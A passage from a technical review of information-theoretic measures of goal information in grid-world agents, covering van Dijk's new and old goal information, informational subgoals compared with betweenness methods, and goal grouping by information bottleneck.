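The difference between 1.06 and 9.4 bits depends partly on how finely one divides the goals. Suppose every cell in van Dijk's grid held four different objects, and the goal was to fetch one of them. Identifying the goal would then take 11.4 bits, but the agent would need the same information as before until it reached the right cell, because the choice of object doesn't affect the route. Splitting goals this way can make the difference arbitrarily large. The 1.06-bit figure is more informative because it changes only when the new goals call for different actions.

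Removing goals can change both numbers. If all the goals were in one of six equal rooms, identifying the goal would take 2.6 fewer bits. If that room also had only one entrance, the agent would need no goal information until it got there, even though the map of the building was the same.

The goal prior has a similar effect. In the example with five goals, if the probability of the goal due east drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and the other four goals share the rest equally, the relevant goal information falls from 0.55 to about 0.12 bit. The agent still turns east every time the rare goal comes up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that behaviour carries no information about the goal if it doesn't depend on the goal, which is true under any prior. But the figure can also be close to 0 for an agent whose behaviour does depend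 on its goal, if the goals that would change its behaviour are rare.

The average also depends on how often each state occurs. Sinanović and Johnson objected to the use of mutual information in neuroscience because experimenters can't present stimuli at the frequencies an animal would meet in the wild, so the result may reflect the experimenters' choice of stimuli. Van Dijk replies that in an artificial world one knows all the probabilities. His reply is sound for grid worlds, but anyone who measured I(G;A|W) in a real animal would have to estimate how often it meets each state with each goal.

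Changing the set of actions can matter even more. If the agent in the five-goal example gains a fifth move, one step diagonally to the north-east, that move becomes the only optimal one for the two north-east goals. The agent therefore no longer has a free choice, and the goal information it needs rises from 0.55 to 1.52 bits. But it reaches those goals in half as many moves, so comparing bits per action between agents with different moves can be misleading.

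Renaming the actions does not change relevant goal information, even if the names change from one state to the next. In the building with two floors, the actions "take the stairs" and "walk along the corridor" could instead be called "go to the ground floor" and "go to the upper floor". I(G;A) then rises from 0 to 1 bit, because the action now identifies the goal's floor, and I(W;A|G) falls from 1 bit to 0. I(G;A|W) stays at 1 bit, because within any one state the same goals still lead to the same movements. Similarly, a robot whose buttons move it in different directions in different rooms may need much more information about where it is than a robot with consistent buttons, but it needs no more information about its goal.

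## New goal information: what each step adds

An agent crossing a room towards the east door uses the same fact at every step, that its goal lies beyond that door. Relevant goal information counts this fact each time because it measures what each action requires on its own. New goal information (I^new) counts only the goal information in the current action that earlier states and actions did not contain.

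Van Dijk writes E_{t−1} for the record of a run before time t. It lists every state and action so far: W_0, A_0, W_1, A_1 and so on up to W_{t−1}, A_{t−1}. The new goal information in state w is

I^new(w) = I(G;A_t|E_{t−1},w)

This is how much an observer learns about the goal from the agent's next action, if they have watched the whole run and can see where the agent is now. Old goal information (I^old) swaps the action and the record:

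I^old(w) = I(G;E_{t−1}|A_t,w)

This is how much the record would add for an observer who has seen only the present state and action.

Van Dijk interprets the two quantities as information flowing into and out of working memory. On this reading, I^new(w) is the least the agent has to load from its persistent store in state w, and I^old(w) is what it can discard there. The work also led to a journal article, *Informational Constraints-Driven Organization in Goal-Directed Behavior* by van Dijk and Polani (2013). Van Dijk gave the same interpretation in a talk of that title, describing a working memory that operates on the relevant part of the goal.

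### An example with two buttons

A machine has two buttons, 0 and 1. The agent's goal is a two-digit code that is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so H(G) is 2 bits. In the first step, the agent gets a reward for pressing the button that matches the first digit. The state is just the step number, so it doesn't show which button the agent pressed before.

Suppose the second step rewards the second digit. The agent needs 1 bit to choose the button. The record contains the first digit, which doesn't help predict the second, so the whole bit is new. Old information is also 1 bit, because someone who sees only the second press knows the second digit and would learn the first from the record.

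Now suppose the second step rewards the first digit again. The agent still needs 1 bit, but an observer who saw the first press already knows what the second will be, so new information is 0. The record adds nothing to what the second press shows, so old information is also 0.

| Digit rewarded in step two | Total, in bits | New | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First again | 1 | 0 | 0 |

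The total is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish an agent that switches to another part of its goal from one that keeps using the same part.

### The 2010 version

Van Dijk and colleagues first defined new goal information as I(G;A_t|A_0,…,A_{t−1},w), which conditions on the past actions and the current state but not on the earlier states.

In a grid world this often makes no difference. If every move succeeds, one can recover all the earlier cells by tracing the agent's moves backwards from its present cell. An optimal agent never walks into a wall, so its moves always succeed. An agent with a low β sometimes walks into a wall and stays where it is, and then the same list of moves can fit two different paths. If transitions are random, as on a slippery floor, one can infer even less from the list of actions about where the agent has been.

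The length of the record matters more. Van Dijk and colleagues averaged over sequences of up to five time steps, while the thesis definition uses the whole run. On a longer route, the agent may have started using some piece of goal information eight or ten moves ago, too early for a five-step record to include. Their map therefore shows what is new to an observer who has watched the agent for only a few moves.

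### Three consequences of the definitions

The three facts below follow from the definitions by short calculations, so they don't depend on any simulation.

The difference between new and old information depends on how much the action and the record each tell about the goal. Together, they give a certain amount of information about it, and one can add up this amount in either order:

I(G;E_{t−1}|w) + I^new(w) = I(G;A_t|w) + I^old(w)

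Rearranging gives

I^new(w) − I^old(w) = I(G;A_t|w) − I(G;E_{t−1}|w)

New information thus exceeds old information in the states where the action contains more goal information than the record does. At the start of a run the agent's record is empty, so all the goal information it uses is new. The equation holds for any agent in any world.

New information also never exceeds the total in the same state, as long as the policy depends only on the state and the goal. To see this, write both quantities as differences in uncertainty about the action:

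I^new(w) = H(A_t|E_{t−1},w) − H(A_t|G,E_{t−1},w)

I(G;A_t|w) = H(A_t|w) − H(A_t|G,w)

The terms after the minus signs are equal because someone who knows the state and the goal already knows the probability of each action, so the record adds nothing. The terms before the minus signs can differ because the record may help someone who knows only the state predict the action, and on average it can't make their prediction worse. The gap between the total and the new information is therefore I(A_t;E_{t−1}|w), which measures how much the record helps predict the action. By the same argument, shortening the record can only raise I^new or leave it unchanged. Using the five-step record of 2010 can therefore cause repeated information to be counted as new, but it can't cause new information to be missed.

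The condition on the policy is necessary. Suppose an agent at the machine presses its first button at random. If it pressed 0, it then presses the first digit of its code, and if it pressed 1, it presses the opposite digit. The second press on its own gives no information about the goal, so the total is 0. An observer who remembers the first press can work out the digit, so the new information is 1 bit. This agent violates the condition because its second press depends on its first, as well as on the state and the goal.

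Finally, the new information in all the actions of a run adds up to what the whole run reveals about the goal:

Σ I(G;A_t|E_{t−1},W_t) = I(G; the whole run)

Here the sum runs over time steps, and each term is the average of I^new(w) over the states the agent may be in at that step. We can prove this by adding up, in order, what each state and action in the run reveals about the goal. The starting state reveals nothing if it is independent of the goal. Each later state reveals nothing beyond what the previous state and action did, if the transition probabilities are the same for every goal. So only the actions add to the total, which can't exceed H(G) because that is all there is to know about the goal.

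If either of these two independence assumptions fails, some of the information comes from the states, and the actions give less information about the goal than the whole run does. The sum still can't exceed H(G). A common way to break an assumption is to stop the simulation when the agent reaches its goal. In a corridor with two possible goals, one further along than the other, the agent walks the same way for both, so an observer can't learn anything about the goal from its actions and can tell which goal it had only from where it stops.

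Suppose every run in van Dijk's grid world took 30 moves and used the average of 1.06 bits of goal information at each move, for a total of about 32 bits. The goal's entropy is 9.4 bits, so at most 9.4 of those 32 bits could be new, or 0.31 bit per move. At least 70% of the information used would therefore repeat what earlier behaviour already contained. A later section describes a related bound for learned options, which are policies an agent follows for several steps at a time.

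### Using the same probabilities throughout

All the terms in these equations must come from the same set of runs. One can also compute relevant goal information by placing the agent in a random cell and drawing its goal independently from the prior, but this removes the link between location and goal that exists during a run.

In the hall with two doors from the background section, each of the two goals on the left has probability 0.45 and each of the two on the right has probability 0.05. An agent that starts in the hall enters the right-hand room only if its goal is there. It then needs 1 bit to choose between the two goals, and all of this information is new. Along these runs, the total in that room is also 1 bit. If we instead place the agent in the right-hand room and draw its goal from the prior, the total is only 0.57 bit, because the agent has to leave nine times out of ten. The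 1 bit of new information exceeds this total only because the two figures describe different situations.

### Estimating new information from simulated runs

Calculating I^new exactly requires going through every possible record. With four moves to choose from at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions, so van Dijk estimates I^new from a sample of simulated runs.

Every goal starts each run with the same probability. After each action, the probabilities are updated by Bayes' rule. Each goal's probability is multiplied by π(a|w,g), the chance that an agent with that goal would have taken this action in this state, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every goal. New goal information is the average fall in uncertainty about the goal from just before an action to just after it.

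In the example with five goals, two lie to the north, one to the east and two to the north-east. The agent goes north two times out of three when its goal is in the north-east. If it goes north, the probability of each northern goal rises from 0.2 to 0.3, that of each north-east goal stays at 0.2, and that of the eastern goal falls to 0.

If the agent's goal is one of the northern ones, identifying it now takes log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits instead of 2.32, so the action has provided 0.58 bit. If the goal is the eastern one, the agent's step east provides 1.58 bits. A north-east goal keeps a probability of 0.2 whichever way the agent goes, so the step provides no information. The average over many runs is 0.55 bit, which equals the relevant goal information for that spot because on the first step there is no record yet and all the information is new.

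(The formula in the thesis has an additional sum over goals. Read literally, it would give an infinite result as soon as any action ruled out a goal.)

Van Dijk estimates old information in a similar way. This also requires the probability of each goal given only the present state and action. The updates along a run don't supply that probability, but one can get it by counting how often simulated agents with each goal take that action in that cell.

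### Where new information comes in

Van Dijk mapped new and old information for a world of six rooms. Both are high around the doorways. Only new information has local peaks at the crossing points, the cells in line with two doorways.

The earlier example of a room with a north door and an east door shows why only new information peaks at a crossing point. Suppose half the goals lie beyond each door. On the way from the south-west corner to the crossing point, the agent's actions reveal nothing about the goal. At the crossing point, it has to choose a door, which takes 1 bit of goal information. The record contains no goal information, so the whole bit is new and there is nothing old to discard. The agent takes in no new information on the rest of the way to the door.

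The position of the peak depends on the policy. Suppose the agent instead always goes north first if it needs the north door and east first if it needs the east door. Its routes are just as short, but it now uses the bit at the first step, in the corner. The peaks on van Dijk's map come from an agent that uses as little goal information as possible in each action, and so puts off the choice until it can't avoid it.

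An agent needs different information about its goal before and after a doorway. Van Dijk describes an agent heading for a goal in the next room. At first it only needs to know that the goal is in another room and which doorway leads there. After going through, it needs to know where in the new room the goal is. The doorway cell itself should add little new information, because an optimal agent that enters from one side always leaves on the other, so the record already determines its next move. The doorway can add new information only if a run begins there. In other runs, the agent has to take in the new information at nearby cells, where it can turn.

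The thesis maps also multiply each value by p(w), the probability of finding the agent in that cell. The result shows how much each cell contributes to the average amount of loading and unloading, but it gives more weight to cells the agent visits often. If the agent visits one cell four times as often as another, half a bit per visit in the first counts as much as 2 bits per visit in the second. A dark patch at a doorway could therefore be partly due to how often the agent passes through it.

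The 2010 map by van Dijk and colleagues shows the amount of new information on arriving in a cell, regardless of how often the agent goes there. Its largest values are also at doorways, as well as at corners. Frequent visits therefore can't fully explain the high values at doorways, although this map has the drawback of the five-step record.

Van Dijk and colleagues also picked out two pairs of cells with similar totals but different amounts of new information. The first pair has the highest totals on the map, and the cell in front of a doorway has clearly more new information than the other. The second pair has about equal totals, but in one cell more of the information was already in use during the preceding steps. They give no figures for the four cells, so the evidence is a difference in shading.

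They also observed that cells with much new information always have a high total, but not every cell with a high total has much new information. The first observation is partly guaranteed by the mathematics, since new information can't exceed the total. The second is a finding about the rooms, because the totals and the new amounts could have followed the same pattern.

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* uses the term "transition states" for the states where an agent has to take new goal information into account. The next section discusses whether these states make good subgoals.

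### Whether the measures describe a working memory

The record E_{t−1} contains everything the agent has done in the run, but working memory has limited capacity. For example, suppose the button machine runs for four steps, rewarding the first digit, then the second, then the first twice, and the agent's working memory holds one digit at a time.

| Step | Digit rewarded | Total | New | Old | Loaded into memory | Dropped from memory |
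|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In step 3 the agent has to load the first digit again because it dropped that digit in step 2. The new information, I^new, is still 0, since the record contains the first press. I^new therefore doesn't count anything that an agent has to reload because its memory is small.

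I^old is wrong in step 4 as a measure of what the agent drops. The agent drops nothing in that step, because it dropped the second digit one step earlier. But I^old stays at 1 bit because the record still contains that digit and the present action doesn't, and it would stay there for as long as the machine kept requiring the first digit. I^old measures information that the agent has used at some point and isn't using now, so its sum over a run can grow without limit, even though the goal has only 2 bits. Van Dijk's wording partly allows for this, since he describes old information as having been available in working memory "at some point" in the past.

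New information is still useful as a lower bound. If the memory holds only things that are also in the record, such as the last few actions, the agent has to load at least I^new at each step, because shortening the record can't lower I^new. It also never has to load more than the total. In the example, the new information adds up to 2 bits, an agent with the one-digit memory loads 3, and the totals add up to 4.

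This limit can fail at a single step if the agent loads information before it needs it. With room in memory for both digits, the agent could load the whole code in step 1 and nothing afterwards, although I^new is 1 bit in step 2. The limit is safer when summed over the run. If the goal can affect the actions only through working memory, the agent has to load at least as much in total as its behaviour reveals. The map of new information therefore shows when goal information first appears in the agent's behaviour, though the agent may have loaded it much earlier.

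Which strategy is better depends on the resources needed to load and hold information. The two-digit memory loads 2 bits instead of 3 but has to hold twice as much. Van Dijk distinguishes the resources needed to get information out of a memory from those needed to keep it there, which he finds harder to define. One could measure how much information the memory carries over from each moment to the next, but this would treat a memory that stays the same like one that the agent updates at every step, and he suspects that the two require different amounts of resources. Neither I^new nor I^old accounts for the resources needed to hold information.

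### When the location already carries the information

Both measures also take the agent's present state as known, and the state often shows part of what the agent has done. In the hall with two doors and four equally likely goals, the agent uses 1 bit to choose the left-hand door. In the left-hand room, it needs another bit to choose between the two goals there. Its memory can replace the first bit with the second, as it did between steps 1 and 2 at the machine. New information is again 1 bit, but old information is 0. The agent's position already shows that it went left, so the record adds nothing.

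The button machine becomes the same kind of case if we add a display that shows the agent's first press, which makes the display part of the state. If the second step rewards the second digit, old information falls from 1 bit to 0, although the agent's use of its goal does not change. If the second step rewards the first digit again, even the total falls from 1 bit to 0, because the agent could now copy the digit from the display without consulting its goal.

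This creates a difficulty for van Dijk's explanation of the doorways, which is that an agent in a doorway can discard the information about which doorway to use. It can, but its location now shows which doorway it has used, and the direction of its next step shows which side the goal is on. I^old leaves out both facts because it is calculated with the state and action already known. The high values around the doorways on his map must therefore come from something else that the route reveals. For example, the agent's choice among several routes between the same rooms may rule out some of the goals ahead. The heavy traffic through doorways will also have raised the values. The map doesn't separate these effects, so the peaks in old information are weaker evidence of unloading than the peaks in new information are of loading.

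Measuring what a particular memory loads would require a model of that memory. Van Dijk builds one elsewhere in the thesis for information about the state. At each step the agent selects one of a fixed number of memory states, and he measures the information the agent takes in beyond what the previous memory state may already provide. One could treat the goal the same way by replacing the record with the memory state M_{t−1}, which gives I(G;A_t|M_{t−1},w). In the four-step example, M_{t−1} is the digit in memory, and the step number shows which digit it is. The measure is then 1 bit in each of the first three steps and 0 in the last, equal to what the agent loads.

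## Subgoals and groups of goals

A person making tea doesn't need to know whether it should be green or black until they open the cupboard. Van Dijk and colleagues propose that an agent reaches a subgoal at points like this, when its actions begin to depend on another part of the goal. On a map of how much new goal information each state requires, the subgoals are therefore the states with high values.

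This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "subgoal". Boiling the water is not a subgoal under it, because an agent does it the same way for green tea and black, though most people would call it one because it is a stage in making any tea. An agent that only ever has one goal has no subgoals, however many stages its task has, because the entropy of its goal is 0 and no action can add information about it. The abstract of *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* accordingly calls these states subgoals "for the current task class".

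Van Dijk and colleagues contrast their definition with methods in which a designer decides what makes a good subgoal in a particular domain. They argue that theirs requires only the parsimony hypothesis. But the designer still has to choose the set of goals and their probabilities, and decide how much new information counts as the "significant" change the definition requires. The choice among equally short routes also matters. In the room with a north door and an east door, it can move the subgoal from the crossing point to the corner where the agent starts.

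### Subgoals in the transition graph

Most reinforcement learning methods for finding subgoals search the transition graph, which has a node for each state and an arrow wherever some action can lead from one state to another. They usually look for a bottleneck, such as a doorway between two rooms. Subgoals have no agreed mathematical definition, as *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure* (2024) points out, and even "bottleneck" has had several meanings.

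*Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Şimşek and Barto, 2004) looks for states that give access to a part of the world the agent has not visited recently. The novelty of a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of recent visits. A state's score is the novelty of the states just after it divided by the novelty of those just before it. For example, an agent might visit the cells in one room an average of nine times each, then walk through a doorway into cells it is visiting for the first time. Novelty rises from 1/3 to 1, so the doorway scores 3. A state that often scores above 2 becomes a subgoal.

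In a world of two rooms, this method picked out the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of the subgoals it found were within two steps of the doorway. It was less precise with six rooms, where it found about 15 subgoals per run, of which 30% were doorways and another 24% were next to one. The agent still learned much faster with these subgoals than without them.

A later measure, from Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, doesn't depend on how the agent happens to wander. Betweenness comes from the study of social networks and counts how many shortest paths go through a state v:

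Σ w_st σ_st(v)/σ_st

The sum runs over all pairs of a starting state s and a destination t, neither of which is v. σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for that pair. A state is a subgoal if its betweenness is higher than that of its immediate neighbours.

In a world of two rooms, betweenness is highest at the two cells on either side of the doorway and slightly lower in the doorway itself. Suppose each room has n cells. Every path between the rooms uses the doorway, so it lies between n² pairs of cells, ignoring direction. The cell next to it in the left-hand room lies between the n − 1 other cells of that room and the n + 1 cells beyond, which makes n² − 1 pairs. That is one fewer than the doorway, but this cell also lies on some of the shortest paths within its own room, which more than make up the difference.

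Under the informational definition, subgoals also tend to fall next to a doorway, but for a different reason. Van Dijk expects large transitions at states where the agent's action doesn't depend on how it got there, because all the goal information in the action is then new. The doorway itself fails this condition, since the agent keeps going the same way. A cell just inside the next room, where routes to different goals separate, can come much closer to meeting it.

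### Crossing points

The two approaches differ more clearly at crossing points, which van Dijk regards as a separate type of subgoal because new information peaks there and old information doesn't.

Betweenness gives all shortest paths equal weight, whereas new goal information depends on which of them the agent takes and on where routes to different goals separate, so betweenness need not peak at a crossing point. Suppose an agent starts three cells west and three cells south of a crossing point, and the north door is three cells north of it. Of the 84 shortest paths from the start to the door, 20 go through the crossing point, so this pair of cells adds 20/84, or about 0.24, to the crossing point's betweenness. But an agent that puts off choosing between the north and east doors always takes one of those 20 paths when it heads for the north door. If each door is three cells from the crossing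 point, only one of the 20 shortest paths between the doors goes through it.

Graph methods can also find subgoals that aren't near doorways. *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills* (Şimşek and Barto, 2007) describes an earlier version that scores each state separately for every starting point. In a world of four rooms, it produced two kinds of subgoals: the eight cells next to the four doorways, and subgoals that led the agent away from two opposite corners of a room, towards the centre. These central subgoals may lie close to crossing points in some layouts, but their scores depend on how many destinations lie beyond them, not on whether the agent can still delay a choice.

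Graph methods can also take account of what the agent wants, because the weights w_st can reflect a probability distribution over reward functions, much like a goal prior. For noughts and crosses, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. The position with the highest betweenness was one from which the player could set up a fork, threatening to win in two ways at once. They also tested a grid without walls in which the penalty for leaving some cells was a hundred times as large as for others. Betweenness peaked at the gaps between the high-penalty cells, where a method that only looks for weakly connected regions would find nothing.

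In *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure*, subgoals also depend on where the agent is. The paper defines a subgoal as a state beyond which other states suddenly become much harder to reach from the agent's current state. A door that opens from only one side may therefore be a subgoal for an agent on that side but not for an agent on the other. The informational definition depends on position because information is new only relative to what the agent did earlier in the run.

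### From subgoals to options

To make use of a subgoal, an agent needs a way of getting there. Reinforcement learning usually represents this as an option, a term from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) for a course of action that can last several steps. An option has three parts:

- a set of start states, in which the agent may choose the option
- an internal policy, which selects the actions while the option is running
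- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

For the option "go to the north door", the start states could be all the cells in the room. The internal policy would take a shortest path to the door, and the option would stop with probability 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere in the room. A single move is also an option, which always stops after one step, so the agent can choose between walking to the door and taking one step east just as it chooses between two moves.

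A subgoal specifies only where the option should stop. In 2004, Şimşek and Barto used the last ten or so states the agent passed through before the subgoal as the option's start states. The option then learned its internal policy from its own rewards, with a large reward for reaching the subgoal, a large penalty for leaving the start states and a small penalty for each step. None of these rewards depends on the agent's overall goal, so the agent can use the same option for many goals.

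In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani use transition states instead of bottlenecks and automatically build a hierarchical policy of options from them. An agent with this policy can go to a crossing point without knowing which door it will need, consult its goal there, and choose an option that takes it to the right door.

### Whether informational subgoals are better

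Researchers usually look for subgoals to speed up learning and to transfer skills to new tasks, and the 2011 abstract gives both as its motivation. It presents transition states as an alternative to bottlenecks but does not claim that agents learn faster with them. In 2010, van Dijk and colleagues observed that hardly anyone had compared the existing methods with one another.

A fair test of subgoals also compares them with random ones. In 2008, Şimşek and Barto compared an agent that had only single moves, one that also had options leading to peaks of betweenness, and one that had single moves and the same number of options leading to random states. In three worlds, each agent learned 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. The betweenness options greatly reduced the number of steps, while the random ones sometimes helped, but much less. In the four-room world of 2007, even random options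 had been remarkably better than single moves alone. So learning faster with informational subgoals than with no options doesn't show that the subgoals are good.

The size of the start sets can also distort the result. When Şimşek and Barto lowered the threshold a state had to reach in their 2007 tests, the subgoals stayed much the same, but the agent could choose each option from more places and learned faster. A test of transition states against betweenness would therefore have to match the start sets as well as the number of options.

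Using transition states to speed up learning has another disadvantage. New goal information depends on the policy, so an agent needs a good policy for every goal before it can find the subgoals. Şimşek and Barto made the same criticism of earlier methods by Stolle and Precup, which required the optimal policies for many tasks. An agent that already has these policies does not need to learn those goals, but the options could still help with goals outside the original set or in other buildings, and later work with neural networks does transfer subgoals in this way. Computing betweenness requires the whole transition graph, but Şimşek and Barto found that an agent could estimate its peaks from short stretches of a random walk.

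In his thesis, van Dijk defends the informational definition on the ground that it explains subgoals by the agent's own need to process information. Bottleneck methods assume that doorways matter and then search for them. With the informational definition, the states around doorways stand out even though the calculation includes nothing specific to doorways. This is a good reason to prefer the definition as an explanation, but it doesn't help an engineer choose a method.

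Evidence about people is even less direct. Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues review two findings in which brain activity matches key predictions of hierarchical reinforcement learning. These findings support the idea that people organise behaviour in levels, but they don't show which kind of subgoal people use, because a hierarchy of options could use either.

*First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification* (2017) mentions relevant goal information as one approach to finding subgoals, but instead analyses recorded paths and places possible subgoals where a turn gives way to straight motion. These points clustered where several paths came together. That fits a bottleneck, where paths from different starting points meet, better than a crossing point, where paths to different goals separate. An experimenter could tell the two definitions apart by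 keeping the layout fixed and changing only the set of goals. Unweighted betweenness predicts that people will keep the same subgoals, while the informational definition predicts that the subgoals will move.

### Dividing the goals into groups

Van Dijk's other way of dividing a task is to put the goals into groups. He adds a variable G̃, which has far fewer values than there are goals, and passes the goal information through it. With six values, for example, the agent can know only which of six groups its goal belongs to. He then looks for the assignment of goals to groups that preserves the information most useful for choosing actions:

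minimise I(G;G̃) over all assignments p(g̃|g), subject to I(G̃;A|W) ≥ C

This is the information bottleneck applied to goals. The floor C now applies to information about the action and not to expected utility. The policy is already fixed, and only the assignment varies. The solution is

p(g̃|g) = p(g̃) exp(−β D(g,g̃)) / Z(g)

where D(g,g̃) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent does for goal g and what it does on average for group g̃, averaged over states. β here is the weight on preserving information about actions. (The thesis prints the formula without β and the minus sign, which would put goals into the groups they fit worst.) Two goals therefore tend to end up in the same group if they call for the same actions in most places.

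This explains why the groups resemble rooms. From outside a room, the routes to any two cells in it are nearly the same, so the agent needs to act differently for the two goals only once it is inside. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be a step apart on the map but require quite different routes.

The table shows how many bits of information about the action each grouping of the goals preserves in the example of the hall with two doors and four equally likely goals, two in each room. The hall, the left-hand room and the right-hand room each count as a single state, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of them.

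| Grouping | In the hall | In each room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one for each room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups, each with one goal from either room | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| All four goals kept separate | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Both ways of forming two groups give 1 bit about the goal, but grouping by room preserves three times as much information about the action. Once the agent is in the right room, it needs the missing third of a bit to choose between the two goals, so it has to consult the full goal again.

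In a world of six rooms, van Dijk set the lower bound as high as possible and computed the groups for three to six values of G̃. Each goal then belonged to exactly one group, and the cells of each group formed a connected region. The boundaries between groups tended to lie at doorways, and with six values the groups closely matched the six rooms.

### A score for the number of groups

The method doesn't determine how many groups to use. To choose the number, van Dijk measures how efficiently the groups use the capacity of the variable:

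I(G;G̃) / log|G̃|

Here |G̃| is the number of groups, and its logarithm is the most information the variable can carry. With four groups, the limit is 2 bits. He compared two to ten groups in several worlds. In three of them, with four, six and nine rooms, the score peaked when there were as many groups as rooms. He suggests that these most efficient groupings are natural abstractions of the environment. In an asymmetric world of six rooms, however, the score peaked at seven groups, with the large north-eastern room split in two.

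The score has a serious weakness. The information I(G;G̃) equals H(G̃) − H(G̃|G), and the second term is 0 when each goal belongs to exactly one group. The score is then H(G̃)/log|G̃|, which depends only on how probable each group is, not on walls, routes or actions. With equally likely goals, it measures only how even the group sizes are. Randomly assigning 120 cells to six groups of 20 would therefore give a perfect score of 1, although knowing the group would hardly help the agent find its way.

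The peaks at the number of rooms come from both this score and the use of groups that already follow the room boundaries. Suppose there are six rooms of equal size and the groups follow their boundaries as closely as possible.

| Number of groups | Sizes of the groups, in rooms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 |
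| 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ½, ½ | 0.98 |

Six groups do well because the rooms are equal in size, but two and three groups do well for the same reason. Van Dijk found a secondary peak at three groups in his six-room world. His actual groups don't follow the walls exactly, and small differences in their size must determine which peak is highest. All the scores he plots lie between 0.97 and 1.

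The problem is clearer when the rooms differ in size. If five rooms have the same size and the sixth is twice as large, one group per room gives a score of about 0.98. Splitting the large room in half makes all seven groups equal and raises the score to 1. This would explain the peak at seven groups in the asymmetric world, and van Dijk notes that the split makes the sizes more uniform. But the higher score gives no reason to think an agent would benefit from treating the large room as two places.

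When goals are equally likely, the score also reaches 1 if each goal is in its own group, which involves no abstraction. The range of two to ten groups excludes this case.

A better guide might be how much information about the action each extra group adds. In the hall example, one group preserves 0 bits, two preserve 1, three 1.17 and four 1.33. The gain drops after two groups, which is the number of rooms. The efficiency score is 1 for both two and four groups, so it doesn't distinguish them. This is one small example, and the gain may not drop at the number of rooms in every building, but unlike the efficiency score, this measure at least depends on what the agent does.

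### Groups that cross walls

Goal information can also help an agent indirectly, by making information about the state useful. In the building with stairs and a corridor, knowing its own floor tells the agent nothing about whether to take the stairs until it also knows the floor of its goal. Van Dijk therefore sets up another bottleneck, which preserves the goal information needed for this:

minimise I(G;G̃) over all assignments p(g̃|g), subject to I(W;A|G̃) ≥ C

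The constraint now concerns how much the state contributes to the action when the agent knows only the group its goal is in. The chain rule for mutual information shows how this relates to the bottleneck that produced the rooms:

I(W;A|G̃) = I(W;A) + I(G̃;A|W) − I(G̃;A)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the grouping, because the policy is fixed. The second term is the quantity that the earlier bottleneck preserves. The only difference from that bottleneck is the last term, which penalizes groups that predict the action without the state.

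In a world of nine rooms, this produced quite different groups. They extended across walls into neighbouring rooms and were arranged roughly evenly around the centre of the world. When there were enough groups, small ones appeared at the centre. Van Dijk interprets the groups as a global frame of reference that gives the general direction of the goal and ignores local obstacles. For example, an agent that knows its goal is in the north-east can use its own position to judge whether to go mainly north or mainly east. He reports that the same pattern appeared in his other worlds.

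The last term of the equation may explain the small central groups. For goals in the north-east corner, the agent mostly goes north or east wherever it is, so its action is fairly predictable from the group alone. For goals in the middle, the right direction depends almost entirely on where the agent is, so giving these goals a separate group makes information about the state more useful. The equation alone doesn't explain why the groups should cross walls. Van Dijk explains this with a frame of reference, but that is his interpretation of the maps and he doesn't derive it.

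These groups also depend on how the actions are defined. In the two-floor building, the bottleneck must keep the goal's floor if the actions are "take the stairs" and "walk along the corridor". If the actions are instead named by the floor they lead to, the agent no longer needs to know its own floor, so this bottleneck need not keep any goal information. The bottleneck that produced the rooms keeps 1 bit in both cases. Van Dijk makes a similar point about his grid worlds, where the north-eastern group is useful only because the agent has separate moves for north and east. If the same action had different effects in different places, he expects that useful groups of this kind would be hard to find.

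## Counting information over a whole task

The measures so far count the information in each decision separately, but each decision also determines which others the agent will face. Van Dijk gives the example of a driver crossing a city. At the first junction, driving straight on into the centre takes no thought, while reaching the ring road means navigating a complicated roundabout. After that, the driver faces one difficult junction after another in the centre but none on the ring road. A method that minimises the information in each decision separately gives the driver no reason to take the roundabout.

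### Where the single-step method fails

A simple change fixes part of the problem. In every round, van Dijk recalculates how often the agent visits each state under its current policy, instead of treating every state as equally likely.

This consistent version of the single-step method still fails in a small example. At the start, action 1 leads to an upper route and action 2 to an equally short lower one. The agent has to alternate between the two actions for four steps on the upper route, but either action works at every step on the lower one. An agent that always takes action 2 therefore reaches the goal with 0 bits of state information. But when the algorithm starts from a random policy, it settles on choosing the two routes equally often, which takes an average of ⅓ bit per step.

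This happens because the agent takes each action half the time on the upper route, so its average habit is also half and half. Compared with this habit, tossing a coin at the start uses no information, and always taking action 2 there uses 1 bit. Using that bit would save 4 bits whenever the agent would otherwise take the upper route, but the single-step method doesn't count the saving.

### Look-ahead information

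Look-ahead information, which van Dijk and Polani introduced in 2011, adds the expected cost of later decisions to the cost of the present one:

I_π(w) = I(w;A) + γ Σ p(w′|w) I_π(w′)

The sum is over next states w′, and p(w′|w) is the probability of moving from w to w′ under the agent's policy. The equation has the same form as the one for utility, with bits in place of rewards.

The first term is the information in the decision at w. In the thesis, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent does in w and what it does on average:

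I(w;A) = Σ π(a|w) log [π(a|w)/p(a)]

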